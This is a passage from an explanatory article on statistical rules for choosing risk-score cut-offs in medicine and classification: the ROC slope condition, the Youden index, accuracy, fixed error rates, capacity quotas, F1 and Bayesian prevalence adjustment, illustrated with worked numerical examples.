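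Keeping the first cut-off in the second population would do more harm than good. Among 10,000 people, it would find 80 of the 100 cancers and add 40 years of life, but its 1,683 false positives would take away 84 years. The stricter cut-off would find only 42 of the cancers and add 21 years, but its 99 false positives would lead to a loss of only 5 years.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show the condition graphically. All points on a straight line with the required slope have the same expected cost, and lines nearer the top-left corner have lower costs. The lowest-cost point on the curve is therefore the one that such a line touches first as it moves down from that corner. In their example, cases without the event outnumber cases with it by five to one, so the slope is 5 if the two errors cost the same, but only 1/5 if a missed case costs 25 times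 as much as a false alarm.

A line drawn to rest on top of the ROC curve passes over any dent in it, so no prevalence or cost ratio could make a point inside the dent the best choice. Such a point may still satisfy the slope condition, so that condition is reliable only on a concave curve.

An ROC curve from a small sample consists of separate points, so the relevant slopes are those of the lines joining them. In Gneiting and Vogel's example of twelve cases, lowering the cut-off to the third-highest score flags two more of the six cases with the event and one more of the six without it. The line between those two points has a slope of 2, so lowering the cut-off is worthwhile if the required slope is less than 2.

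### What the Youden index assumes

The Youden index is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, or the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. It stops rising where one more point of sensitivity costs exactly one more point of the false-positive rate, which is where the slope is 1. Putting 1 into the slope condition gives

*H*/*B* = π/(1 − π), and therefore *t* = π.

The cut-off with the highest Youden index maximises expected utility only if the right risk threshold equals the prevalence. The ROC curve has a slope of 1 at this cut-off, which means the score is equally probable with and without the event and leaves a person's risk at the population average. Choosing a cut-off by the Youden index means acting on everyone whose score puts them above average risk, regardless of whether the action is as minor as sending a leaflet or as serious as removing an ovary.

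In *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950), the statistician William Youden had a different use in mind for his index. He wanted an objective way to rate tests and to decide whether two of them really differ. The index has an advantage for this purpose because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) adds that the index compares a cut-off with acting at random, which scores 0 because it reaches the same share of people with and without the event. According to Rousson and Zumbrunn, Peirce had already defined the same quantity, which he called the "science of the method". He distinguished it from the "utility of the method", which became net benefit.

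Youden also wrote that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010) quotes and corrects this remark in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. Later researchers have often repeated the idea in a milder form. For example, *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, which compares ways of setting cut-offs on mental health questionnaires, states that the index assumes sensitivity and specificity are equally important.

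Giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight treats a missed case and a false positive as equally bad only when half the population has the event. At a prevalence of 10%, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to one person in every thousand, and one percentage point of specificity corresponds to nine. Equal weighting then treats one missed case as being as bad as nine false positives.

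de Paula and colleagues make the assumption sound stricter than it is. They write that the index implicitly takes the costs to be equal and the event to be as common as its absence. Those two conditions together are sufficient, but by their own equation a rare event with a suitably high cost for missing it also gives a slope of 1. At a prevalence of 10%, the Youden cut-off is exactly right for a doctor whose threshold is 10%.

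Doctors can check whether the Youden cut-off is right for them by imagining that they have no score. As the previous section showed, it is then better to act on everybody if the prevalence is above *t* and on nobody if it is below. The Youden cut-off is right when these two policies would be equally good, which they usually are not. Van Calster and colleagues observe that reasonable thresholds are often below the prevalence when the default is to intervene, and above it when the default is to do nothing. The Youden index would then recommend too few interventions in the first case and too many in the second. Among their 894 women with ovarian tumours, for example, the prevalence was 49%, but even the most reluctant clinicians consulted would give the advanced operation at a risk of 40%.

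### How much the Youden cut-off loses

The two normal distributions cross at 0.75, midway between their means, so the Youden cut-off is 0.75 at every prevalence. Here is how it compares with the best cut-off among 1,000 people when the prevalence is 10% and *H*/*B* is 1/4.

| | Youden cut-off | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| Risk at the cut-off | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 | 0.58 |
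| False-positive rate | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| True positives | 77 | 58 |
| False positives | 204 | 89 |
| Youden index | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Net benefit per person | 0.026 | 0.036 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 1.29 misses 19 more cases and avoids 115 false positives. Four false positives cancel the benefit of one true positive, so avoiding 115 is equivalent to gaining about 29 true positives. After subtracting the 19 missed cases, the higher cut-off has a net gain of about 10 true positives per 1,000. The Youden cut-off loses more than a quarter of the net benefit that the score could provide.

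The loss is greater when the score is weaker. de Paula and colleagues show that the distance between the two cut-offs depends on how fast the likelihood ratio changes around the Youden point. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means *d* apart, the distance here is exactly ln(2.25)/*d*. In the next table, only *d* changes.

| Distance between the means | AUC | Youden cut-off | Best cut-off | Net benefit per 1,000, Youden | Net benefit per 1,000, best |
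|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.87 | −30.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 1.77 | 78.3 | 80.4 |

The choice of rule hardly matters when the score discriminates very well, because few people score between the cut-offs that the rules select. When the score discriminates poorly, most people's risk is close to the prevalence of 10% and well below the treatment threshold of 20%, so doctors should treat very few of them. The Youden cut-off still selects 42% of the population, which is much worse than treating nobody.

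Rousson and Zumbrunn used data from 4,658 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. They predicted these deaths from age, sex, body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure. The Youden cut-off was a predicted risk of 0.306, almost exactly the prevalence, as expected for a calibrated model. They then calculated the net benefit of this cut-off for people with other thresholds. As those thresholds moved away from 0.306, the net benefit soon fell below that of treating everybody or of treating nobody.

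The share of people who have the event on each side of the Youden cut-off determines when treating everybody or nobody would be better than using that cut-off. For the normally distributed scores with means 1.5 apart, 27.5% of people above the cut-off have the event, compared with 3.2% of those below it. Treating nobody is therefore better if the risk threshold is over 27.5%, and treating everybody is better if it is under 3.2%. The slope condition can lead to either policy when the threshold is extreme enough, but maximizing the Youden index cannot, because the index is zero at both ends of the curve.

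The costs also made a large difference in de Paula and colleagues' analysis of blood tests for past coronavirus infection. When the two errors had unequal costs, replacing the Youden cut-off with one based on the slope condition lowered the estimated cost of misclassification by up to 63%. A reduction was expected, since they define their cut-off as the one with the lowest cost.

A cut-off that depends on the prevalence can also be mistaken for a biological threshold. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* simulated groups of patients whose risk of death changed smoothly with a risk factor, with no threshold. ROC analysis still produced an apparently optimal cut-off in every group, and it closely followed the group's average level of the risk factor (correlation 0.99). If risk rose in a straight line, the Youden index would put the cut-off exactly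 at the average, because the risk there would equal the prevalence. Two hospitals could therefore publish different critical levels of heart function only because one has sicker patients. When the simulated risk did jump at some level, ROC analysis located the jump if it was large compared with the gradual trend.

### Smits's two populations

Smits illustrates the problem with a fictitious test that has three possible cut-offs, applied to two groups of 120 people with prevalences of 25% and 75%. The test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. The counts at the lowest cut-off are as follows.

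| | Prevalence 25% | Prevalence 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people correctly flagged | 24 of 30 | 72 of 90 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 54 of 90 | 18 of 30 |

Smits supposes that the decision maker considers a false positive and a false negative equally costly. The best cut-off is then the highest of the three in the first group and the middle one in the second. The Youden index depends only on sensitivity and specificity, so it selects the middle cut-off in both groups. In effect, it weights a missed patient three times as heavily as a false alarm in the first group and one third as heavily in the second.

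He compares the cut-offs by weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between test and diagnosis that allows for chance. He says that it may favour a different cut-off from expected cost. The same thing happens with expected cost, however. For the normally distributed scores with means 1.5 apart and *H* equal to *B*, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is 1.48 at a prevalence of 25% and 0.02 at 75%, while the Youden cut-off is 0.75 at both prevalences.

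Few people would change their values in this way. Smits gives the example of an oncologist testing for lung cancer, which was more common in men. Choosing cut-offs by the Youden index for each sex separately would imply that the oncologist minds a missed cancer more in a woman than in a man, which is hard to imagine.

He nevertheless defends the index in some settings. A health system typically screens populations in which the disease is rare, and a positive result may lead only to advice to see a doctor. It then makes sense to tolerate many false alarms in order to miss very few cases, and at low prevalence the Youden index weights a missed case more heavily than a false alarm. Where the disease is common, a positive result is more likely to lead straight to an invasive procedure. False positives are then more serious, and the index gives them more weight.

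This supports the direction of the weights more than their size. If one person in a hundred has the disease, the Youden cut-off is right when a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in a thousand has it, the ratio must be 999, even though a visit to the doctor costs the same in both populations. A programme's ratio might happen to be near 99, but someone would have to estimate it to know, and could then put the estimate directly into the slope condition. Smits advises researchers not to use the index by default. In the early stages of developing a test, when nobody knows the prevalence or the consequences of an error, he would set no cut-off and report a measure such as the AUC.

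### Highest accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Every error lowers it by the same amount, so maximising accuracy maximises expected utility exactly when *H* = *B*, which means a threshold of 50%. Accuracy is highest at the point where the ROC curve has a slope of (1 − π)/π.

For the same normal scores at a prevalence of 10%, that slope is 9 and the cut-off is 2.21. The rule acts on 36 people in 1,000, of whom 24 have the event, and misses the other 76 cases. It is correct 91.2% of the time, compared with 90% for never acting. If *H*/*B* is 1/4, its net benefit is 21 per 1,000, lower than the Youden cut-off's 26. The right threshold is then 20%, so the 10% implied by the Youden index is too low and the 50% implied by accuracy is too high.

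When an event is very rare, it is hard to be more accurate than a rule that never predicts it. Provost and Fawcett point out that if one case in a thousand is fraudulent, a program that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. They conclude that accuracy is suitable only when the two classes are roughly balanced and the errors cost the same. Equal costs are enough on their own, provided that the prevalence in the test data matches the population. If investigating an honest customer were as bad as missing a fraud, it would be sensible not to investigate customers with a one-in-a-thousand risk. This looks absurd because the costs are clearly unequal. Provost and Fawcett find it hard to imagine any field where they are equal, and give the sorting of mushrooms into edible and poisonous as an example of unequal costs.

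Software often applies the same assumption by default, predicting the event whenever its probability is at least one half. Dominitz and Manski call this a convention rather than a principle.

Accuracy and the Youden index can also mislead researchers who have already chosen a sensible threshold and only want to compare models. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX and applied the same 10% threshold before and after. Net benefit did not fall, but accuracy and the Youden index both worsened. Recalibration had raised the predicted risks, so more women crossed the threshold, which led to more cancers found but also more unneeded operations. At a 10% threshold, the extra cancers found justify the extra operations. Accuracy and the Youden index give those cancers too little weight because they imply thresholds of 50% and, in this sample, 49%.

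### The corner and the point of equal rates

A perfect test would have a sensitivity of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, which is the top-left corner of the plot. One popular rule picks the point on the curve closest to that corner. It minimises

(1 − sensitivity)² + (false-positive rate)².

Setting the change in this sum to zero gives a slope equal to the false-positive rate divided by the share of cases missed. The corner rule therefore maximises expected utility exactly when

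*H*/*B* = π/(1 − π) × false-positive rate/(1 − sensitivity),

with both rates taken at the chosen point. It is difficult to see why anyone's values would satisfy this. The harm of a needless biopsy would have to depend on the shape of the test's ROC curve, and replacing the test with a better one would change it.

Another rule picks the point where sensitivity equals specificity, so that the share of ill people the test misses equals the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. *A multivariate Bayesian model for assessing morbidity after coronary artery surgery* used this rule to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. The article states that the rule minimises the number of errors if the two groups are equally large and have normal distributions with equal spreads. Its argument depends on both conditions. Equal spreads make the curve symmetrical, so its slope is 1 at the chosen point,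 and a prevalence of one half makes 1 the optimal slope when the two errors have equal costs. In other cases, the rule is optimal only if *H*/*B* equals the prevalence odds times the curve's slope at that point. The rule can also be justified when the errors have equal costs and the prevalence is unknown, because equal error rates then minimise the worst possible average loss.

The Youden index, the corner rule and the equal-rates rule all choose the same cut-off on a symmetrical curve, such as the one in the normal example, but they generally disagree on other curves. The epidemiologists Neil Perkins and Enrique Schisterman pointed this out in 2006, when researchers were using both the Youden index and the corner rule and calling each result optimal.

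The Youden index and the corner rule can give different thresholds because the corner rule squares the two error rates before adding them. Maximising the Youden index minimises the sum of the unsquared rates, however that sum is divided between them. Squaring penalises the larger rate more heavily, so the corner rule makes the rates more equal at the expense of a higher sum. On a concave curve, the point it selects always lies between the Youden point and the point of equal error rates, unless all three coincide.

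Blood markers often have a long tail of high values, which makes the ROC curve lopsided. Suppose scores follow exponential distributions, with an average of 1 among people without the event and 4 among people with it. Sensitivity is then the fourth root of the false-positive rate, and the AUC is 0.80. The next table shows each rule applied at a prevalence of 10%, with *H*/*B* again 1/4.

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Slope | Threshold for which the rule is right | Net benefit per 1,000 |
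|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 30.3% | 0.8% | 9 | 50% | 28.4 |
| Highest expected utility | 48.1% | 5.3% | 2.25 | 20% | 36.1 |
| Youden index | 63.0% | 15.7% | 1 | 10% | 27.6 |
| Closest to the corner | 69.3% | 23.1% | 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.4 |
| Equal sensitivity and specificity | 72.4% | 27.6% | 0.66 | 6.8% | 10.5 |

All five rules use the same marker and patients, but they imply thresholds ranging from 7% to 50%. A doctor whose threshold was 8% would do best with the corner rule, but only by coincidence, because at a prevalence of 30% the rule would give the same cut-off and imply a threshold of 24%.

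Another criterion, which Smits says was the most popular in medical testing, is to choose the cut-off with the highest odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive result among people with the event divided by the odds among people without it. With normally distributed scores, the odds ratio rises without limit as the cut-off moves further out in either direction, so the criterion never gives a usable cut-off. For example, with means 1.5 apart, the odds ratio is about 12 at the Youden cut-off and 53 at a cut-off of 3, where the test misses 93% of cases.

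### Are the rates relevant to treatment at all?

Dominitz and Manski reject ROC curves as a guide to treatment and say they know of no coherent way to use one to choose a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. These are calculated separately for people with and without the disease, and a doctor deciding on treatment doesn't know which group the patient is in. Dominitz and Manski therefore call both rates irrelevant and say the doctor needs the probability of disease given what can be observed. Van Calster and colleagues partly agree, as they consider the share of events among people above the threshold more clinically relevant than sensitivity.

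The objection applies to every rule that uses only the true-positive and false-positive rates, including choosing the cut-off by the Youden index or by distance from the top-left corner of the ROC plot. A doctor cannot work out a patient's risk from these rates without knowing the prevalence.

But the slope condition combines the rates with the prevalence. At a score of 1.29, the slope of the curve in the first example is 2.25. Multiplying by the prevalence odds of 1/9 gives odds of 1/4, or a risk of 20%. This is Bayes' theorem, and its result is the probability that Dominitz and Manski ask for, conditional on the score. Comparing it with *t* brings in the utilities. The rates alone are therefore insufficient for a decision, but they are still relevant to it. Dominitz and Manski also list Provost and Fawcett among the researchers who use the curve without knowing the losses from each error,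 but the lines that Provost and Fawcett draw across it include both the prevalence and those losses.

Only the indirect route is available in a case-control study, where researchers recruit fixed numbers of people with and without the disease, perhaps a hundred of each. The share of ill people at a given score then depends on those numbers and can't be applied to patients elsewhere. The recruitment numbers don't affect the likelihood ratio, so a doctor can combine it with the prevalence in their own clinic. De Paula and colleagues warn that this prevalence has to come from outside the study. The likelihood ratio must also hold for the doctor's patients, which it may not if the study's healthy group consisted of volunteers.

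Dominitz and Manski's criticism is stronger when people with the same score differ in other ways. Their thresholds vary with patients' characteristics. In one of their examples, American advice on colorectal cancer screening implies a higher threshold for people aged 76 to 85 than for those aged 50 to 75. For people over 85, whom screening is likely to harm more than it helps, the threshold is effectively 100%. A ROC curve that pools these ages has one slope at each cut-off and mixes patients whose risks and utilities differ. Separate curves for each age group, used with that group's own prevalence, *H* and *B*, would solve the problem if each group had enough patients to estimate its curve.

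## Rules that fix an error rate or a capacity

Organisations often choose a cut-off to meet a limit. A screening programme may accept false alarms in at most 5% of healthy people, a hospital may insist on finding 90% of cancers, and a clinic may have only 50 appointments. An organisation can follow such a rule without stating *H* or *B*, but, as with the Youden index, we can calculate the threshold that the rule implies.

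### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Many rules meet a 5% limit on the false-positive rate, including acting on a random 5% of everybody. In 1933 the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved which rule finds the most cases. They wrote about testing hypotheses, where rejecting a true hypothesis corresponds to a false positive. For risk scores, their lemma is as follows:

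No rule with a false-positive rate of at most α has a higher sensitivity than the rule that acts when the score's likelihood ratio is at least *k*, where *k* is chosen to make the false-positive rate exactly α.

The proof is a comparison with any rival rule that has the same false-positive rate. The two rules differ only over the people on whom one acts and the other doesn't. Because their false-positive rates are equal, the group that only the likelihood-ratio rule acts on and the group that only the rival acts on contain the same share, *a*, of all people without the event. Every score in the first group has a likelihood ratio of at least *k*, so that group contains at least a share *ka* of all people with the event. Every score in the second has a ratio below *k*, so that group contains at most *ka*. The rival therefore cannot have a higher sensitivity. Nor can a rival with a lower false-positive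 rate, because its group contains a share smaller than *a* of the people without the event.

*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, explains the lemma in economic terms, treating the false-positive rate as a limited budget. Acting on one more score raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and the likelihood ratio is the gain in sensitivity per unit of false-positive rate. The best use of the budget is therefore to act first on the scores with the highest likelihood ratios. At the cut-off, *k* is the sensitivity that a slightly looser limit would add per unit of false-positive rate.

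The lemma requires a single cut-off only if a higher score always has a higher likelihood ratio. Suppose scores average 0 in both groups but have a standard deviation of 2 among the sick and 1 among the healthy. With a 5% limit on the false-positive rate, acting on scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 finds 33% of cases, while acting only on scores above 1.645 finds 21%.

The lemma doesn't set the limit. Neyman and Pearson compared choosing it to deciding whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. The answer depends on the punishment and the danger to the community. They wrote that the balance "must be left to the investigator".

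### One limit, many thresholds

In the example with normally distributed scores whose means are 1.5 apart, a 5% limit puts the cut-off at 1.645, because 5% of a standard normal distribution lies above that value. The sensitivity is 1 − Φ(0.145), or 0.44. The likelihood ratio at the cut-off is exp(1.5 × 1.645 − 1.125), or about 3.8.

At a prevalence of 10%, multiplying the odds of 1/9 by 3.8 gives a risk of about 30% at the cut-off. The rule is best for someone who thinks a true positive is worth a little over two false positives. At a prevalence of 1%, the risk at the same cut-off is about 4%, and for the rule to be best there, a true positive would have to be worth 26 false positives. The next table gives the implied thresholds for this limit and two other common rules.

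| Prevalence | False-positive rate of 5% | Sensitivity of 90% | Acting on the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 4.8% | 43% |
| 50% | 79% | 31% | 96% |

The implied threshold also depends on how well the score discriminates. If the means were 3 apart instead of 1.5, the 5% limit would imply a threshold of 15% at a prevalence of 10%, half the earlier value, although neither the patients nor the treatment had changed.

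Limiting the false-positive rate lets researchers set the cut-off before they know the prevalence or have collected many cases, because the cut-off of 1.645 depends only on the scores of people without the event. In their first worked example, Neyman and Pearson show that the same cut-off is best however far above 0 the mean score of people with the event lies.

### Targets for sensitivity

Van Calster and colleagues argue that requiring a sensitivity of at least 90%, so that doctors miss no more than one cancer in ten, has no basis in decision analysis. The requirement could lead to very different thresholds depending on the specificity and the prevalence. In the table above, the 90% target implies that one missed case is as bad as about 2 false positives at a prevalence of 50% and about 220 at a prevalence of 1%.

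A regulator may leave a hospital no choice, however, by licensing only tests that find 90% of cases. The hospital should then treat the 90% as a minimum and choose the best rule that meets it. With a prevalence of 10% and a threshold of 3%, the best cut-off in the normal example already has a sensitivity of 94%, and the hospital should not raise the cut-off just because the regulator would allow it. With a threshold of 10%, the best cut-off has a sensitivity of only 77%, and lowering it to reach 90% would reduce net benefit by the equivalent of 6 true positives per 1,000 people.

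This reply is a better defence of the hospital than of the regulator, who still had to choose 90% and could have derived a target from *H* and *B*. But a regulator may have a reason to limit an error rate directly if people respond to the limit. Suppose a company must spend €5 million on a trial to apply for approval of a drug, and approval would earn it €100 million. If the regulator approves fewer than 5% of useless drugs, a company that knows its drug is useless will lose money on average by applying. The limit then reduces the number of useless drugs submitted. The expected-utility threshold doesn't account for this effect because it takes the risk of each case as given.

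### A fixed number of places

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, distinguish independent decisions from decisions that share a quota. Prescribing a cheap drug to one patient does not stop a doctor from prescribing it to the next, so the expected-utility threshold applies to each patient separately. But when only one intensive-care bed is left, the decision to give it to a patient depends on who else needs it.

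If *H* and *B* are the same for everyone, the expected gain from acting, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, rises with the risk *p*. The best policy is then to fill the places from the highest risk down, as long as the expected gain is positive. Suppose a clinic has 50 places for 1,000 people with the normally distributed scores and a prevalence of 10%. The 50 people at highest risk score above about 2.02, and 30 of them have the event. The risk at the cut-off is about 43%.

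This doesn't mean that the clinic considers a false positive three quarters as bad as a true positive is good, as a threshold of 43% would normally imply. Its doctors might be glad to act at a risk of 10% if they had room. The difference is due to the price of a place, meaning the utility that one more place would add. Calling this price λ, the clinic should act when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* ≥ λ, or *p* ≥ (*H* + λ)/(*H* + *B*).

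With *B* = 1 and *H* = 1/9, the threshold without a quota is 10%. The next table shows how the price changes with the number of places.

| Places per 1,000 people | Places used | Risk at the cut-off | True positives | Price of a place, in true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 43% | 30 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 100 | 27% | 47 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 200 | 15% | 67 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 281 | 10% | 77 | 0 |

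With 300 places, the clinic should leave 19 empty, because acting on anyone else would do more harm than good on average. Even a clinic with few places may need to leave some empty if the event is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, only 11 people in 1,000 have a risk of 10% or more, so a clinic that always filled its 50 places would give most of them to people who should not have them. A correct ranking is enough to fill places in order, but the clinic needs calibrated risks to know when to stop.

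The benefit of one more place can be large. *Managing admission and discharge processes in intensive care units* simulated a unit with different numbers of beds. Cutting capacity from 35 beds to 30 led to seven more deaths on average, or 1.4 per bed removed, even when the unit chose its patients to minimise deaths. When it chose them to maximise profit, there were more than eleven extra deaths.

Hospitals can sometimes add capacity. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers calculate a model's net benefit when resources are limited. In their example, having only three intensive-care beds reduces the net benefit of an admission model. Allowing the hospital to convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovers part of the loss but increases the harm from each false positive. The hospital should convert a bed only when the expected gain to the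 next patient exceeds the expected loss to surgery.

Staff time can also be the scarce resource. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for palliative care, set its threshold by the share of patients for whom clinicians wanted alerts, and valued the outcomes separately. It also accounted for patients who would get appropriate care without an alert. Under any quota, giving a place to someone who would have received the same care anyway does not improve their care.

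### Comparing models when places are limited

When two models fill the same number of places from the same group, each extra true positive for one model means one fewer false positive. The model that puts more people with the event in those places is therefore better, whatever *H* and *B* are. Flores and colleagues prove that, at a fixed quota, net benefit, sensitivity and precision (the share of the people acted on who have the event) all rank models in the same order. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* gives an example from hospital readmissions, with two models whose AUCs were 0.85 and 0.73. Staff saw about the same number of patients with either model, but the one with the higher AUC correctly predicted many more readmissions and saved more money.

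If the quota is not yet known, Flores and colleagues suggest the AUC, which summarises the ranking over all cut-offs, including those for quotas that a hospital with three to ten beds will never have. For independent decisions with an unknown threshold, they prefer measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0).

### Ranking by risk or by benefit

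Ranking by risk is right if everyone with the event gains equally from a place and everyone without it loses equally. If instead a preventive programme would remove a tenth of one man's 40% risk of a heart attack and half of another man's 20% risk, it would lower the first man's risk by 4 percentage points and the second man's by 10, so the second should get the place. If people also need places for different lengths of time, the right comparison is the gain per day, since a patient who needs a bed for ten days may keep out five who need it for two days each.

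The difficulty is that nobody observes what would have happened to the same person under the other decision. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the two rankings using five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches and small school classes. In most of the trials, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, but the estimates were very uncertain, and the job-training trial showed no visible trend.

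The trial of small classes was the only one in which ranking people by predicted benefit was clearly better than ranking them by risk. The other trials had too little data to tell the two apart. Sharma and Wilder then simulated much better predictions of benefit by letting the ranking use people's actual outcomes. Benefit ranking then did better than risk ranking in all five trials, and usually still did after they deliberately biased the data. These gains are best read as an upper limit, because no real programme could know outcomes in advance and some outcomes reflect luck.

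Some policymakers may want to help those at highest risk even if others would benefit more. Sharma and Wilder found that where ranking by benefit worked, this preference usually had to be strong to justify ranking by risk instead. Policymakers would have to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least about 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th. For a programme with no trial data on who benefits, ranking by risk is still a reasonable start, but only if there is some reason to think benefit rises with risk.

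### The F1 score

With a quota, whether someone gets a place depends on the other people waiting. Maximising the F1 score has a similar effect even when there is no shortage. Machine-learning researchers often use this score when the event is rare. It is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which they call recall:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is twice the number of people acted on who have the event, divided by the sum of the number acted on and the number with the event. Acting on one more person with risk *p* adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is larger than the current F1, so for calibrated risks the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest F1 the model can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this result and a version for uncalibrated scores.

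The threshold therefore depends on the model's own performance. For the normally distributed scores at a prevalence of 10%, it changes as follows.

| Distance between the means | AUC | Highest F1 | Threshold that maximises F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 41% |

If the risks are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the model can achieve, so it can never exceed 50%. A better model would therefore make doctors demand a higher risk before treating, even if the treatment's harms and benefits were the same. If the model is useless and gives everyone the prevalence as their risk, acting on everybody gives the best F1, however rare the event is. Lipton and colleagues warn about this in a system that assigns 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. If the system loses the information it needs to recognise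 a rare label, maximising the average F1 over labels can make it assign that label very often.

They also show that the decision for a case can depend on the risks of the other cases. A case with a risk of 10% is worth acting on if every other case has a lower risk. If many of the other cases have a risk of 50%, the highest F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the 10% case falls below it. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) proposes a replacement with a similar problem, since its best threshold is half the precision at that threshold.

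The F1 formula leaves out true negatives. Researchers developed F1 for information retrieval, where counting the millions of irrelevant documents that a search engine leaves out is of no use. In medicine, it matters that a healthy person avoids surgery. Net benefit has no term for true negatives either, but it includes them through *H*, the difference between operating on a healthy person and leaving them alone. F1 has no such term to set, and its value depends on which outcome counts as the event. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, F1 is 0.82 if malignant tumours are the event and 0.76 if benign ones are.

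*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, assesses 32 measures on two criteria. A measure should have its best expected value when the predicted risks are correct, and it should either describe purely statistical performance or account properly for the costs of errors. F1 is the only measure that fails both. Maximising it would also set too high a threshold for the women with ovarian tumours. ADNEX reaches an F1 of 0.82 at the 10% threshold, so its highest F1 must be at least 0.82. Maximising F1 would therefore mean reserving the advanced operation for women whose true risk was about 41% or more, which is above every threshold that the clinicians proposed.

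## Bayesian rules when the risk is uncertain

The rules described so far treat the risk at each score as known. But a model estimates that risk from a limited sample, and the people in that sample may differ from a doctor's current patients. Bayesian methods give the unknown risk a probability distribution and average over it.

### Bayes decision rules

A Bayes decision rule chooses the action with the lowest loss, averaged over everything that is still unknown given the data. For a yes-or-no decision, we can measure the loss from whichever action would have been better. Acting on someone without the event then loses *H*, and failing to act on someone with it loses *B*. If the risk is *p*, the expected losses are:

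act: (1 − *p*)*H*

do not act: *pB*

When the risk *p* is known, acting has the lower expected loss if *p* is above *H*/(*H* + *B*), which is *t*. The Bayes rule can therefore differ from the expected-utility threshold only when *p* is uncertain.

*Statistical Inference Lecture Three* (Shaw, 2022) proves that choosing the best action for the data in hand is also the best policy to set before seeing any data. A policy's average loss is a sum over every set of data a doctor might see, where each term is the probability of that set times the expected loss given it. The action chosen for one set affects only its own term, so minimising each term separately minimises the sum. A doctor can therefore decide from the observed results alone and ignore results the tests might have produced.

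### Moving a model to a population with a different prevalence

In Bayesian terms, the prevalence is the prior probability that a patient has the event, before anyone knows the score. The earlier adjustment for a new prevalence replaces the old prior in a prediction with the new one.

Suppose a model from a specialist clinic, where 40% of patients have cancer, estimates a 20% risk for a woman at a general hospital, where 10% do.

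odds according to the model: 0.20/0.80 = 0.25

likelihood ratio: 0.25 ÷ (0.40/0.60) = 0.375

odds at the general hospital: 0.375 × (0.10/0.90) = 0.042

Her risk is therefore 4%. With a 10% threshold, a doctor would operate if they used the model unchanged, but not if they adjusted it. At the general hospital, only women with a predicted risk of 40% or more would have a real risk of at least 10%.

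Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the same adjustment as a single formula. If π is the old prevalence and π′ the new one,

new risk = *p*(π′/π) / [*p*(π′/π) + (1 − *p*)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)].

For the woman above, this is 0.05/(0.05 + 1.20), again 4%. The formula also corrects models developed on case-control data.

The adjustment doesn't remove errors in the original prediction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error keeps the same size in log-odds, although it may grow or shrink as a probability. If the woman's risk at the clinic's prevalence should have been 25% instead of 20%, her adjusted risk should be 5.3% instead of 4%.

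Sometimes the new prevalence is unknown because the new patients have no diagnoses yet. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the predictions alone. They start from the old prevalence and average the predictions to get a new estimate. They then adjust every prediction to that estimate and average again, repeating these two steps until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a test flags 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones, and its predictions are calibrated for a prevalence of 50%. A positive result then means a risk of 80% and a negative result a risk of 20%. If 26% of people in a new population test positive, the average predicted risk is 36%. Recalculating each person's risk with 36% as the prevalence gives a new average of 27%. Repeating this step gives 22%, and the estimates eventually settle at 10%. This is correct, since a prevalence of 10% would produce 8% true positives and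 18% false positives, which add up to the observed 26%.

With a real model the estimate is rougher. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with equal numbers in each class and applied it where the true prevalence was 10%. Their procedure estimated 14.7%. Adjusting the predictions to this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true prevalence. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes updating the prior after each case and reports better estimates than the older procedure on two standard image datasets.

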